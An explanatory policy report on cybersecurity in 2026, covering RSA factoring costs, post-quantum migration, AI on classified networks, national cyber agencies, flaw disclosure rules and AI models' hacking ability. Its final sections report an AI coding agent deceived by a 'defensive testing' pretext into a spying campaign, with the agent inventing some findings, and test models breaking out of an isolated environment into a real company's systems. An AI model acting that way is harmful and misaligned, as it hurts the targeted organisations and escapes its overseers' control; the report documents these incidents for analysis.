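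From 2020 the public record for factoring RSA numbers was 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier on Security, 2020) reports that the computation took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) records the date and the larger prime factor. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from the company's Claude model. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

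*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 GPUs were working at once. These were idle machines, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs, and the underlying mathematics did not change.

The standard formula for the sieve's running time shows how much harder longer keys are. Leaving out a correction that shrinks as N grows, the work is proportional to

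exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

For 896 bits, ln N is 621.1 and the whole exponent is 56.74. For 1024 bits, ln N is 709.8 and the exponent is 60.14. The ratio is therefore e^(60.14 − 56.74) = e^3.40, or about 30.

| Key length (bits) | Exponent | Work compared with 896 bits | Public factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 54.84 | 0.15 | February 2020 |
| 862 | 55.79 | 0.39 | 3 September 2026 |
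| 896 | 56.74 | 1 | 19 September 2026 |
| 1024 | 60.14 | 30 | None known |
| 2048 | 81.02 | 35 billion | None known |

By this formula, the 896-bit number would have needed about 18,000 core-years with 2020 software and processors, so each GPU did as much work as about 600 cores.

At the same efficiency, a 1024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years. Ten thousand GPUs could do that in just over a month, at a cost of about $16 million if each rents for $2 an hour. The true cost could differ severalfold, mainly because the equation-solving stage needs more memory and faster links as the numbers grow. The cost is also falling. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents had found a cheaper way to factor such keys and had cut the cost of forging signatures made with them.

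Any state with a large AI data centre can therefore probably break a 1024-bit key that it cares about, and an agency with its own code-breaking machines may have been able to do so for years. American standards stopped accepting these keys for most purposes after 2013, but old equipment still uses them. By the same calculation, breaking a 2048-bit key, the current norm, would take about 10^12 GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

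### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Faster factoring on GPUs is a reason to retire 1024-bit RSA keys, and 2048-bit keys would be enough to counter it. Quantum computers are the reason to abandon RSA altogether, because a large one could quickly factor even 2048-bit numbers with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that this would take fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It also lists 21 as the largest number anyone has factored with Shor's method.

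Governments can't wait until a quantum computer can break current encryption to protect their messages, because a foreign agency can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that the NSA listed this practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as one of its concerns. The threat is much greater for a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years than for a bank login that expires in minutes.

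In 2026 an executive order moved the deadline for American federal agencies to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of these systems to speed up the switch, list every place they use public-key encryption and decide what to do about equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the government in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

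The warning came two days after Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the replacements. Its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm against the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main American standards. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, an outside panel of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking the encryption in use would take at least 10^301 operations, but expected the attack to improve.

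Switching from RSA to lattice-based encryption still makes sense, because a known quantum algorithm would break RSA on a machine that engineers can describe, while the attack on lattices is far from practical. But a government that builds one algorithm permanently into a satellite or a power station is taking a bigger risk than it seemed to be a year ago. The NSA wants systems whose owners can replace the algorithm later. The American standards agency has also chosen a backup, HQC, which uses different mathematics.

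### Commercial AI on classified networks

Intelligence agencies and armed forces once built most of their secret software themselves or through specialist contractors. They now also use general-purpose AI models from commercial companies. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so someone has to install a copy of the model on approved servers inside the network.

In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a classified system for American intelligence agencies. Later that year Palantir, a data-analysis company, began offering Anthropic's Claude on secret-level systems, where Claude became part of Maven, the military's software for analysing intelligence and finding targets. In 2025 Los Alamos put OpenAI models on a supercomputer called Venado and moved the machine to a classified network for the three weapons laboratories.

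The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over contract limits that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep the limits, while the Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from defence work, and Anthropic sued. xAI and OpenAI reached agreements with the Pentagon in February 2026.

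On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote that both levels go no higher than secret information. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* also includes top secret work. The latter two are probably right, since Level 6 already covers secret data and Level 7 would otherwise have little purpose.

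The announcement did not mean that all eight companies' products were in use. Some companies were still settling details, and the Pentagon gave neither dates nor prices. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out that one of the eight, Reflection, had not publicly released a model. She also complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no contract terms beyond "lawful operational use" and had offered only user numbers as evidence of success. The Pentagon had counted 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, but that platform is unclassified, so the figure does not measure use for classified work.

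The wording of an AI company's contract with the government matters more on classified networks than on ordinary ones. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. On a classified network, it may not see what users ask and can't easily withdraw a copy the government already has, so its main remaining power is to refuse to supply the next version.

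### Protecting computers that thousands of people share

Classified machines like El Capitan get much of their protection from isolation, but insiders can break that isolation. In February 2018, Russian authorities arrested engineers at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. Security staff noticed when the engineers connected the machine to the internet.

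A research centre has to admit outside users, who typically log in from their universities through a program called SSH, using a password or a secret key file. They prepare their work on a small group of login computers and send it to a queue for the main machine. American guidance from 2024 advises centres to keep the login, computing, storage and management zones separate. Someone who steals a chemist's password should then be able to reach the chemist's files but not the controls of the whole machine.

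In May 2020 attackers broke into about a dozen European supercomputing centres. Edinburgh's national supercomputer, ARCHER, went offline on 11 May, and centres in Germany and Switzerland also closed to users. The security team of EGI, a European network of research computing centres, found that the attackers used stolen SSH logins to move from one victim to the next. Many scientists have accounts at several centres, so once the attackers controlled one machine, they could steal the logins of people who used it to connect to another.

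In some cases the intruders mined cryptocurrency, at one site only at night to avoid notice. Elsewhere they left tools for gaining full control of the machines and erasing their tracks, for reasons that never became clear. Several of the centres were working on Covid-19, which led to speculation about spying, but investigators published no evidence of it. ARCHER's operators made every user replace their password and key before using the system again.

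Similar attacks continued. In February 2021 the security company ESET described Kobalos, a small hidden program it had found on research clusters, mostly in Europe. On many of them the attackers had also replaced the SSH program with one that recorded passwords. ESET could not tell what the attackers wanted.

The alleged theft from Tianjin would be far larger than either. Copying the 10 petabytes at 10 gigabits per second would take about three months of continuous transfer. Such traffic would be obvious on an office network, but a supercomputing centre sends out huge datasets every week, so a slow theft is harder to detect there.

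Several centres tightened their rules after 2020. Jülich requires users to specify which network addresses may use their key, and the Swiss national centre introduced keys that expire after a day and require a second proof of identity. These measures make a stolen key much less useful, but they inconvenience scientists who travel or whose programs log in automatically overnight.

Other defences conflict with the purpose of the machines. A supercomputing centre cannot block every program it has not approved, as a bank can, because it exists to run programs that its users have just written. Ordinary firewalls slow large data transfers, so many centres send these through simpler filters instead. Installing a security update may mean restarting thousands of processors and losing jobs that have been running for days, which tempts managers to wait. Until they install it, any user, or anyone with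 a user's password, can try to exploit the flaw it fixes from inside the system.

The Genesis Mission will make access harder to control because its AI agents will work across several laboratories, and each agent will need valid logins for all of them. An attacker who took over one agent could move from site to site, as the intruders of 2020 did, without stealing a new password for each one.

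## How governments organise cyber defence and attack

A supercomputing centre can tighten its own login rules, but it has no legal power to break into its attackers' computers. States give that work to cyber agencies. A government has five jobs to assign: protecting its own networks; helping power, water and banking companies; spying on foreign networks; disrupting opponents' computers; and deciding what to do with newly found software flaws.

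Spying, defence and disruption conflict with one another. An agency that spies through a flaw in an office router has a reason to keep the flaw secret, while an agency that protects hospitals using the same router wants the maker to fix it at once. A disruptive attack can also end a spying operation, because an opponent whose server fails will look for an intruder. If one agency does all three jobs, its staff can share what they know, but the spies may win every internal dispute. Dividing the work among several agencies means that someone has to settle disputes between them.

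### The American agencies

Much of the current US system goes back to the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, which President George W. Bush set up by secret directive in January 2008. President Obama published a summary of its twelve parts in 2010. When the initiative began, federal agencies connected to the internet at several thousand points, and it aimed to cut these to a number that officials could monitor with shared sensors, called EINSTEIN. Other parts linked the agencies' cyber operations centres, strengthened classified networks, and began work on deterrence, supply chains and the government's role in protecting private infrastructure. The NSA's huge data centre in Utah also began under the initiative.

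EINSTEIN worked less well than its planners hoped because it mostly looked for known attacks. In 2015 the government disclosed that intruders had stolen the records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the next year that the sensors provided some coverage for only 29 of 489 known flaws in common software.

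Four US agencies now handle most cyber defence and attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and advises companies and local governments. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and sets security rules for classified and military systems. The military's Cyber Command attacks opponents' networks and defends the Pentagon's. Since 2010, whoever leads the NSA has also led Cyber Command, so one person can weigh spying through a foreign computer against disabling it. The FBI investigates domestic computer break-ins and can ask a court for permission to remove an attacker's software from private machines.

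The FBI used that power in December 2023 against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had hidden its traffic by routing it through hundreds of American home and small-office routers. Two months later, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published instructions for finding the group in the networks of power, water and transport companies. The agencies said it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

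CISA can order civilian government agencies to fix security flaws, but it can rarely order companies to. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* notes that private firms own most American infrastructure and usually have no duty to cooperate. In a national emergency, CISA is supposed to coordinate the civilian response, yet it has no clear power to direct other agencies. Its main tools are advice, free testing and exercises. Gottumukkala (2026), then its acting director, told Congress that one exercise before the football World Cup brought more than 40 agencies to a stadium in Philadelphia.

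Since 2021 a National Cyber Director in the White House has coordinated policy across the agencies, without commanding any of them.

### The strategy of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the White House published a new cyber strategy. *White House Unveils President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) describes six "pillars" meant to guide action and spending.

| Pillar | Main promises |
|---|---|
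| Shape adversary behaviour | Use offensive and defensive operations and other state powers against attackers; encourage companies to disrupt hostile networks |
| Promote common-sense regulation | Simplify security rules and reduce the cost of following them |
| Modernise and secure federal networks | Adopt quantum-resistant encryption and AI defence tools; buy modern products faster |
| Secure critical infrastructure | Protect energy, finance, telecoms, data centres, water and hospitals, and their supply chains |
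| Sustain superiority in critical and emerging technologies | Stay ahead in AI, quantum computing and blockchain; persuade other countries to adopt American AI |
| Build talent and capacity | Train and recruit more cyber workers |

The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that every pillar of the strategy resembles earlier government policy. However, the strategy's tone is more aggressive, and its proposal for companies goes further. Under President Biden, officials wanted companies to share information and build safer products. The new strategy suggests that companies might attack hostile networks themselves, a practice known as "hack-back" that American law currently forbids.

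Attackers often work through machines they have hijacked, so a company that strikes back may disable a hospital's server instead of a criminal's. The Congressional Research Service lists unanswered questions, including who would approve targets and who would pay for mistakes. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, Ferren doubts that many companies would volunteer, because a foreign state could retaliate against them or prosecute their staff.

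Opinions of the strategy depend partly on what people expect from a document of four or five pages. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* welcomes the warning to attackers and the promise to respond to cyberattacks with more than cyber operations, but calls the strategy a statement of goals because it does not match resources to them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* (2026) notes that the strategy assigns no work to any agency and names no foreign opponent, whereas Trump's 2018 strategy named four. Detailed plans with tasks and deadlines for particular agencies followed the 2018 and 2023 strategies. The new strategy also has a plan, but according to CSIS much of it is classified.

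The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, announced a joint unit of the Justice and State Departments, the FBI and the Pentagon, so that arrests and diplomacy could accompany attacks on hostile networks. He also planned trials with particular industries, such as water in Texas and beef in South Dakota, according to CyberScoop's *Sean Cairncross lays out what’s coming next for Trump’s cyber strategy*.

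Ferren's main objection is that Cyber Command lacks capacity. It already had trouble finding enough people, and the war with Iran added to its work. He also doubts that attacks will do much to stop a state as capable as China. The administration could also have put pressure on China through the sanctions it planned after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telecoms companies, but it paused them to protect trade talks. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, asks whether aggressive operations can make up for half-hearted defence. CSIS wants more offence, but it argues that leaders will hesitate to attack if they fear damaging retaliation at home, which is a reason to think offence cannot make up for weak defence.

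### The cuts at CISA

CISA's staff fell by more than a third, from about 3,400 before Trump's second term to about 2,200 in June 2026, while its budget fell less sharply. CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026) reports that Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave these staffing figures to Congress and said that 2,800 would be ideal.

| CISA's budget | Billions of dollars |
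|---|---|
| Start of Trump's second term | about 3.0 |
| 2026 bill in Congress | 2.6 |
| 2027 request from the administration | just over 2.0 |
| 2027 House bill | 2.4 |

One administration document puts the 2027 cut to CISA's budget at $707 million, and another puts it at $361 million. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) suggests that they use different starting points, since Congress had not passed the department's 2026 budget when officials wrote them. Cybersecurity Dive reports a third figure, $386 million, from the detailed request. The House bill would provide more money than the request, but Democrats still called it a $250 million cut, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

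A water company would easily notice the programme cuts in the request. CISA would carry out perhaps 240 fewer penetration tests, in which its staff try to break into an organisation's network and report how they did it. That is a cut of about 60 percent, which implies that the agency now does around 400 a year. It would also lose 71 of the field advisers who help utilities and local governments, and spend 75 percent less on sensors in infrastructure networks. However, it would gain 53 state coordinators and $66 million to buy tools that protect federal networks.

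The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026) criticises the gap between what the government says and what it is willing to fund. An executive order on cybercrime, signed on the day the strategy was released, gave CISA more work, including training for state and local governments. EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) found no detailed plan for how a smaller CISA would do this work.

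The administration replies that CISA had strayed from its core mission of protecting federal networks and infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million* reports that the administration's budget office accused the agency of focusing more on censorship, meaning its past work with technology companies against false claims about elections. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, answered that this work cost $2 million in 2023, less than a thousandth of the agency's budget. If he is right, ending it would account for very little of a cut of hundreds of millions of dollars.

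Mullin's case for a smaller agency is stronger. He told Congress that 2,800 people would be enough if CISA relied more on partners and the savings helped states and cities protect themselves. But when he spoke, the administration had not proposed moving any of that money to the states.

He is also right that the agency can grow from here. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that members of Congress complained in August that officials were planning to hire while proposing to abolish nearly 900 positions. The two plans are compatible because many positions are empty. The proposal would leave 2,865 positions, about 665 more than the number of people at work in June. But hiring has been slow. About 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearance in September, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires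 awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of Palantir. At his Senate hearing, LoSapio promised to analyse the gaps that the cuts had left and denied that the Capitol came under attack on 6 January 2021 (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). Two senators, one from each party, then planned to hold up his nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

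The capacity CISA lost to the cuts is well documented, but the effect on American defences is harder to establish. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that the agency had become less responsive, and the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) described high turnover and vacancies among CISA's leaders. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* notes, however, that some experts doubted how well the agency protected infrastructure even before the cuts. Nobody has yet shown which successful attacks a larger CISA would have stopped, and members of Congress have asked the GAO to examine the effects of the cuts.

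### China's agencies

In China, the Communist Party oversees the country's cyber organisations. Xi Jinping chairs the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the Cyberspace Administration of China serves as the commission's office. The administration writes rules on data and online content, and can order security reviews of foreign products. In 2023, after one such review, it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron.

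China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, investigates cybercrime and grades the country's networks on a five-level scale, with stricter tests for the more important ones. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, carries out much of the spying on foreign governments and companies. The Cyberspace Force, which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) formed in April 2024 when it broke up its Strategic Support Force, conducts military operations.

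| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating policy | National Cyber Director | Party commission and the Cyberspace Administration |
| Protecting civilian networks | CISA and agencies for particular industries | Police, Cyberspace Administration and industry ministries |
| Foreign spying | NSA and CIA | MSS and PLA |
| Disrupting opponents | Cyber Command; FBI with court orders | Mainly PLA Cyberspace Force |
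| Collecting or judging new flaws | Board of several agencies | Industry ministry collects reports; no published process for using them |

Chinese agencies also buy a lot of hacking from private companies, which makes the division of work less clear in practice. In February 2024 someone leaked hundreds of internal documents from one of these companies, i-Soon. A year later American prosecutors indicted eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. The prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked for at least 43 police and state security bureaus, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and sometimes broke in before it had a buyer. The indictment gives only the prosecution's case, but the leaked documents describe the same kind of business. This system can reach many targets cheaply, though leaders in Beijing probably find it hard to know what every provincial bureau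 has bought.

The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign also cuts across the official division between China's military and its civilian intelligence service. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen allies linked the campaign to three Chinese companies that, they said, supplied both the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Ministry of State Security (MSS).

China's 15th Five-Year Plan sets the goal of becoming a "cyber superpower", along with similar goals for manufacturing, quality, aerospace and transport. Xi Jinping has used the phrase since 2014, and it covers much more than hacking. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Mei Danowski of the research group Natto Thoughts describes four parts: protecting important infrastructure, building up a domestic security industry, fighting cybercrime and controlling what people see online. The plan is the first five-year plan to call for backup and disaster-recovery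 systems. It also adds security assessments for cloud services and calls for "secure and reliable" products, which in practice means fewer foreign ones.

Asking for backups makes sense if planners expect some attacks to succeed. However, the published plan is a poor guide to China's own cyber attacks. Outsiders learn about Chinese operations abroad mainly from victims, leaks and foreign governments.

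### One flaw in two systems

Suppose a popular office router has a flaw that lets an outsider take control without a password, and its maker does not know about it.

If an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a router, the US government follows the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker. The process grew out of a 2008 directive by President George W. Bush, and its published rules date from 2017. The analyst's agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies within one working day. They then have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If the agencies cannot agree on whether to disclose the flaw, a board votes. Its members include the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, the FBI, CISA's parent department, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and State. They consider how many people use the router, how likely someone else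 is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and what spies would lose if the maker fixed it.

If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year.

The process has large gaps. It does not cover a flaw whose details the government never receives. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock a terrorist's iPhone and said it did not know enough about the method to submit it for review. The government also publishes little about results. It disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had come before the board in earlier years, but did not say how many it kept secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its review, without saying whether it had used them first.

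The NSA used EternalBlue, an attack on a flaw in Windows, for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of a theft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April. In May, the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

Whether keeping a flaw is reasonable depends partly on how soon others will find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 privately held flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7 percent of them within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who used public records of bugs in browsers and phones, put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. If the yearly rate r stays constant, the share still secret after five years is (1 − r)^5:

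RAND's rate: 0.943^5 ≈ 0.75
15 percent a year: 0.85^5 ≈ 0.44
20 percent a year: 0.80^5 ≈ 0.33

Spies could expect to keep three out of four flaws secret for five years at RAND's rate, but only one in three at the highest rate. Each flaw that someone else finds is a chance for a criminal or a rival state to attack people at home. AI models that find flaws quickly should raise the rate, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

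A private American researcher who finds the router flaw has no general duty to tell the government. She can report it to the maker instead, and CISA may not hear of it until attacks begin. As part of the government's response to AI, an executive order of June 2026 made the Treasury a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Members of Congress asked why CISA had not received the job. According to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*, Mullin answered that attackers mostly use AI for financial gain. That explains an interest in banks, but the Treasury has no comparable experience with routers or power stations.

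Under a rule that took effect in September 2021, a Chinese router maker that learns of a security flaw in its products must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The report must describe the product, the affected versions and the technical nature of the flaw. The rule also applies to foreign companies that supply such products in China. Independent researchers may tell the maker without telling the ministry, although the ministry encourages them to report too. They normally may not publish the flaw before a fix exists, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the maker.

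A fix often takes months. Google's security researchers usually give a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If a company needs all 90, the Chinese state could know about the flaw for 88 days while every customer remains exposed. The ministry shares reports with the police and with China's national computer emergency team. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council traced the sharing further, to organisations including a regional office of the MSS.

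China has enforced the purpose of its rule on reporting software flaws, if not always its exact wording. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used inside a vast number of other products, and told its American maintainers, as security specialists elsewhere recommend. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

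It is less clear that the rule has given Chinese spies more flaws to use. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in attacks through unknown flaws. Google counted 7 such flaws used by Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. These figures show no steady trend and include only attacks that someone detected. Chinese agencies also had other sources of flaws before 2021. At a contest in Chengdu in 2018, a researcher won $200,000 for breaking into an iPhone. *MIT Technology Review* reported that hackers used almost the same method against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw two months later.

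I expect the rule's main effect to be on the number of flaws the Chinese state learns about. The American board reviews flaws that the government has found or bought, and discloses a few dozen a year. The Chinese state receives, free of charge, the flaws that a whole industry finds while fixing its own products. An agency needs only a few good ones, though many must be useless for spying.

### Britain, the European Union and Japan

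Britain gives more of the work to a single agency. Its National Cyber Security Centre, founded in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The centre advises companies, handles serious incidents and gets fake websites taken down. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, fell from about 5 percent in 2016 to about 2 percent in 2018. A separate National Cyber Force, staffed by GCHQ, the military and the foreign intelligence service, carries out attacks. GCHQ also decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Its default is to disclose them, and a judge-led watchdog reviews its decisions, but agencies outside intelligence have less influence than they do on the American board.

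The EU has no equivalent of the NSA or Cyber Command, because member states keep control of spying and military operations. It sets common rules and helps national teams work together, with support from its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Operators of essential services must give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Since September 2026, makers of digital products have had the same deadline for reporting flaws that attackers are already using. The EU requirement for product makers is much narrower than China's, which also covers flaws nobody has exploited. More than 50 security specialists nevertheless warned in 2023 that governments could misuse the reports for spying, and that hackers would try to steal a database of unfixed flaws.

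Japan long did less than any of these countries, partly because its constitution protects the secrecy of communications. In May 2025 its parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defence". They let the government collect technical data, such as network addresses, from traffic that crosses or passes through Japan, but not the content of messages or data from purely domestic traffic. Police may break into a server used for an attack and disable it, and the prime minister can order the armed forces to help against a sophisticated foreign operation. An independent commission must normally approve the intrusion beforehand. The government is introducing the powers in stages through 2027. Intrusions will be awkward when the server is in a friendly country that has not agreed to them.

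## Frontier AI models in state cyber programmes

The best commercial AI models can now carry out a complete break-in on a poorly defended test network, and can find and repair software flaws with little human help. Cyber agencies want to use these models and keep them from opponents. No agency is known to have built one, so governments depend on a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese.

### Tests on simulated networks

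The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to the network and must get through about 20 machines in four separate zones. The route has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and the testers record how far it gets.

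Frontier models' scores on a simulated cyberattack have risen quickly. In March 2026, according to a summary by Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on eighteen months of tests using The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company. The best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt, but none had finished it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release, became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July the two best models were succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts.

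That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, the open-weight model from China's Moonshot. The table combines their results (CAISI, 2026) with earlier ones.

| Model | Weights | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
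| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (China), June 2026 | Open | 11 | 0 |

One success in ten attempts is useful to an attacker who can try again. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, 22 attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). However, ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and failures on a real network might alert someone. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way through. CAISI appropriately concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

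The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76 percent, against 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on for ordinary customers, to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

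The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this lag at 4 to 7 months for models released up to June 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. The seven-month estimate comes from cyber ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Kimi K3 fits the pattern, since it got slightly further on The Last Ones than a closed model released about five months earlier. AISI warns that open-weight models may take longer to match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. Companies have also released stronger closed models since these tests.

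### Real software and real targets

The Pentagon's DARPA tested defensive uses of AI on real programs in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 with seven finalist teams. The teams' systems had to find flaws in widely used open-source software, prove that each flaw was real by triggering it, and write a patch, all without human help. Of the flaws the organisers had planted, the systems together found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These are better evidence of the systems' ability, because a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that experienced programmers have overlooked for years.

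Google had a similar success outside a competition in July 2025, when its Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program used in most phones and browsers. Only attackers had known about the flaw until then, and SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM survey in which companies that used AI heavily for security saved more than $2 million per breach. This evidence is weaker because companies that buy advanced security tools probably have better security in other ways too.

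The best-documented attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had built a control system around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The operators told the model it was doing defensive testing for a client. It then searched about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government for weaknesses, broke in where it could, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people made a few key decisions.

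The campaign succeeded against only a small number of its targets. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source programs. The model sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic could read the operators' instructions, so its account of what the model did is credible. Outsiders have less reason to rely on its attribution of the campaign to China, because the company named no victims and published little that others could check.

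In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that the company had believed to be isolated. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an accident rather than a state operation, but it answers one objection to the British results, because the models broke into a working company's systems that nobody had set up as a target.

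### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in *International Security* in 2017 that there is no single balance between attack and defence for cyberspace as a whole. Each side's result depends on what it stands to gain and what it must spend, mostly on skilled people and well-run organisations rather than on code. Her main case was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. She estimated that the attack very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, contrary to the common view that attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one way in while defenders must guard every one.

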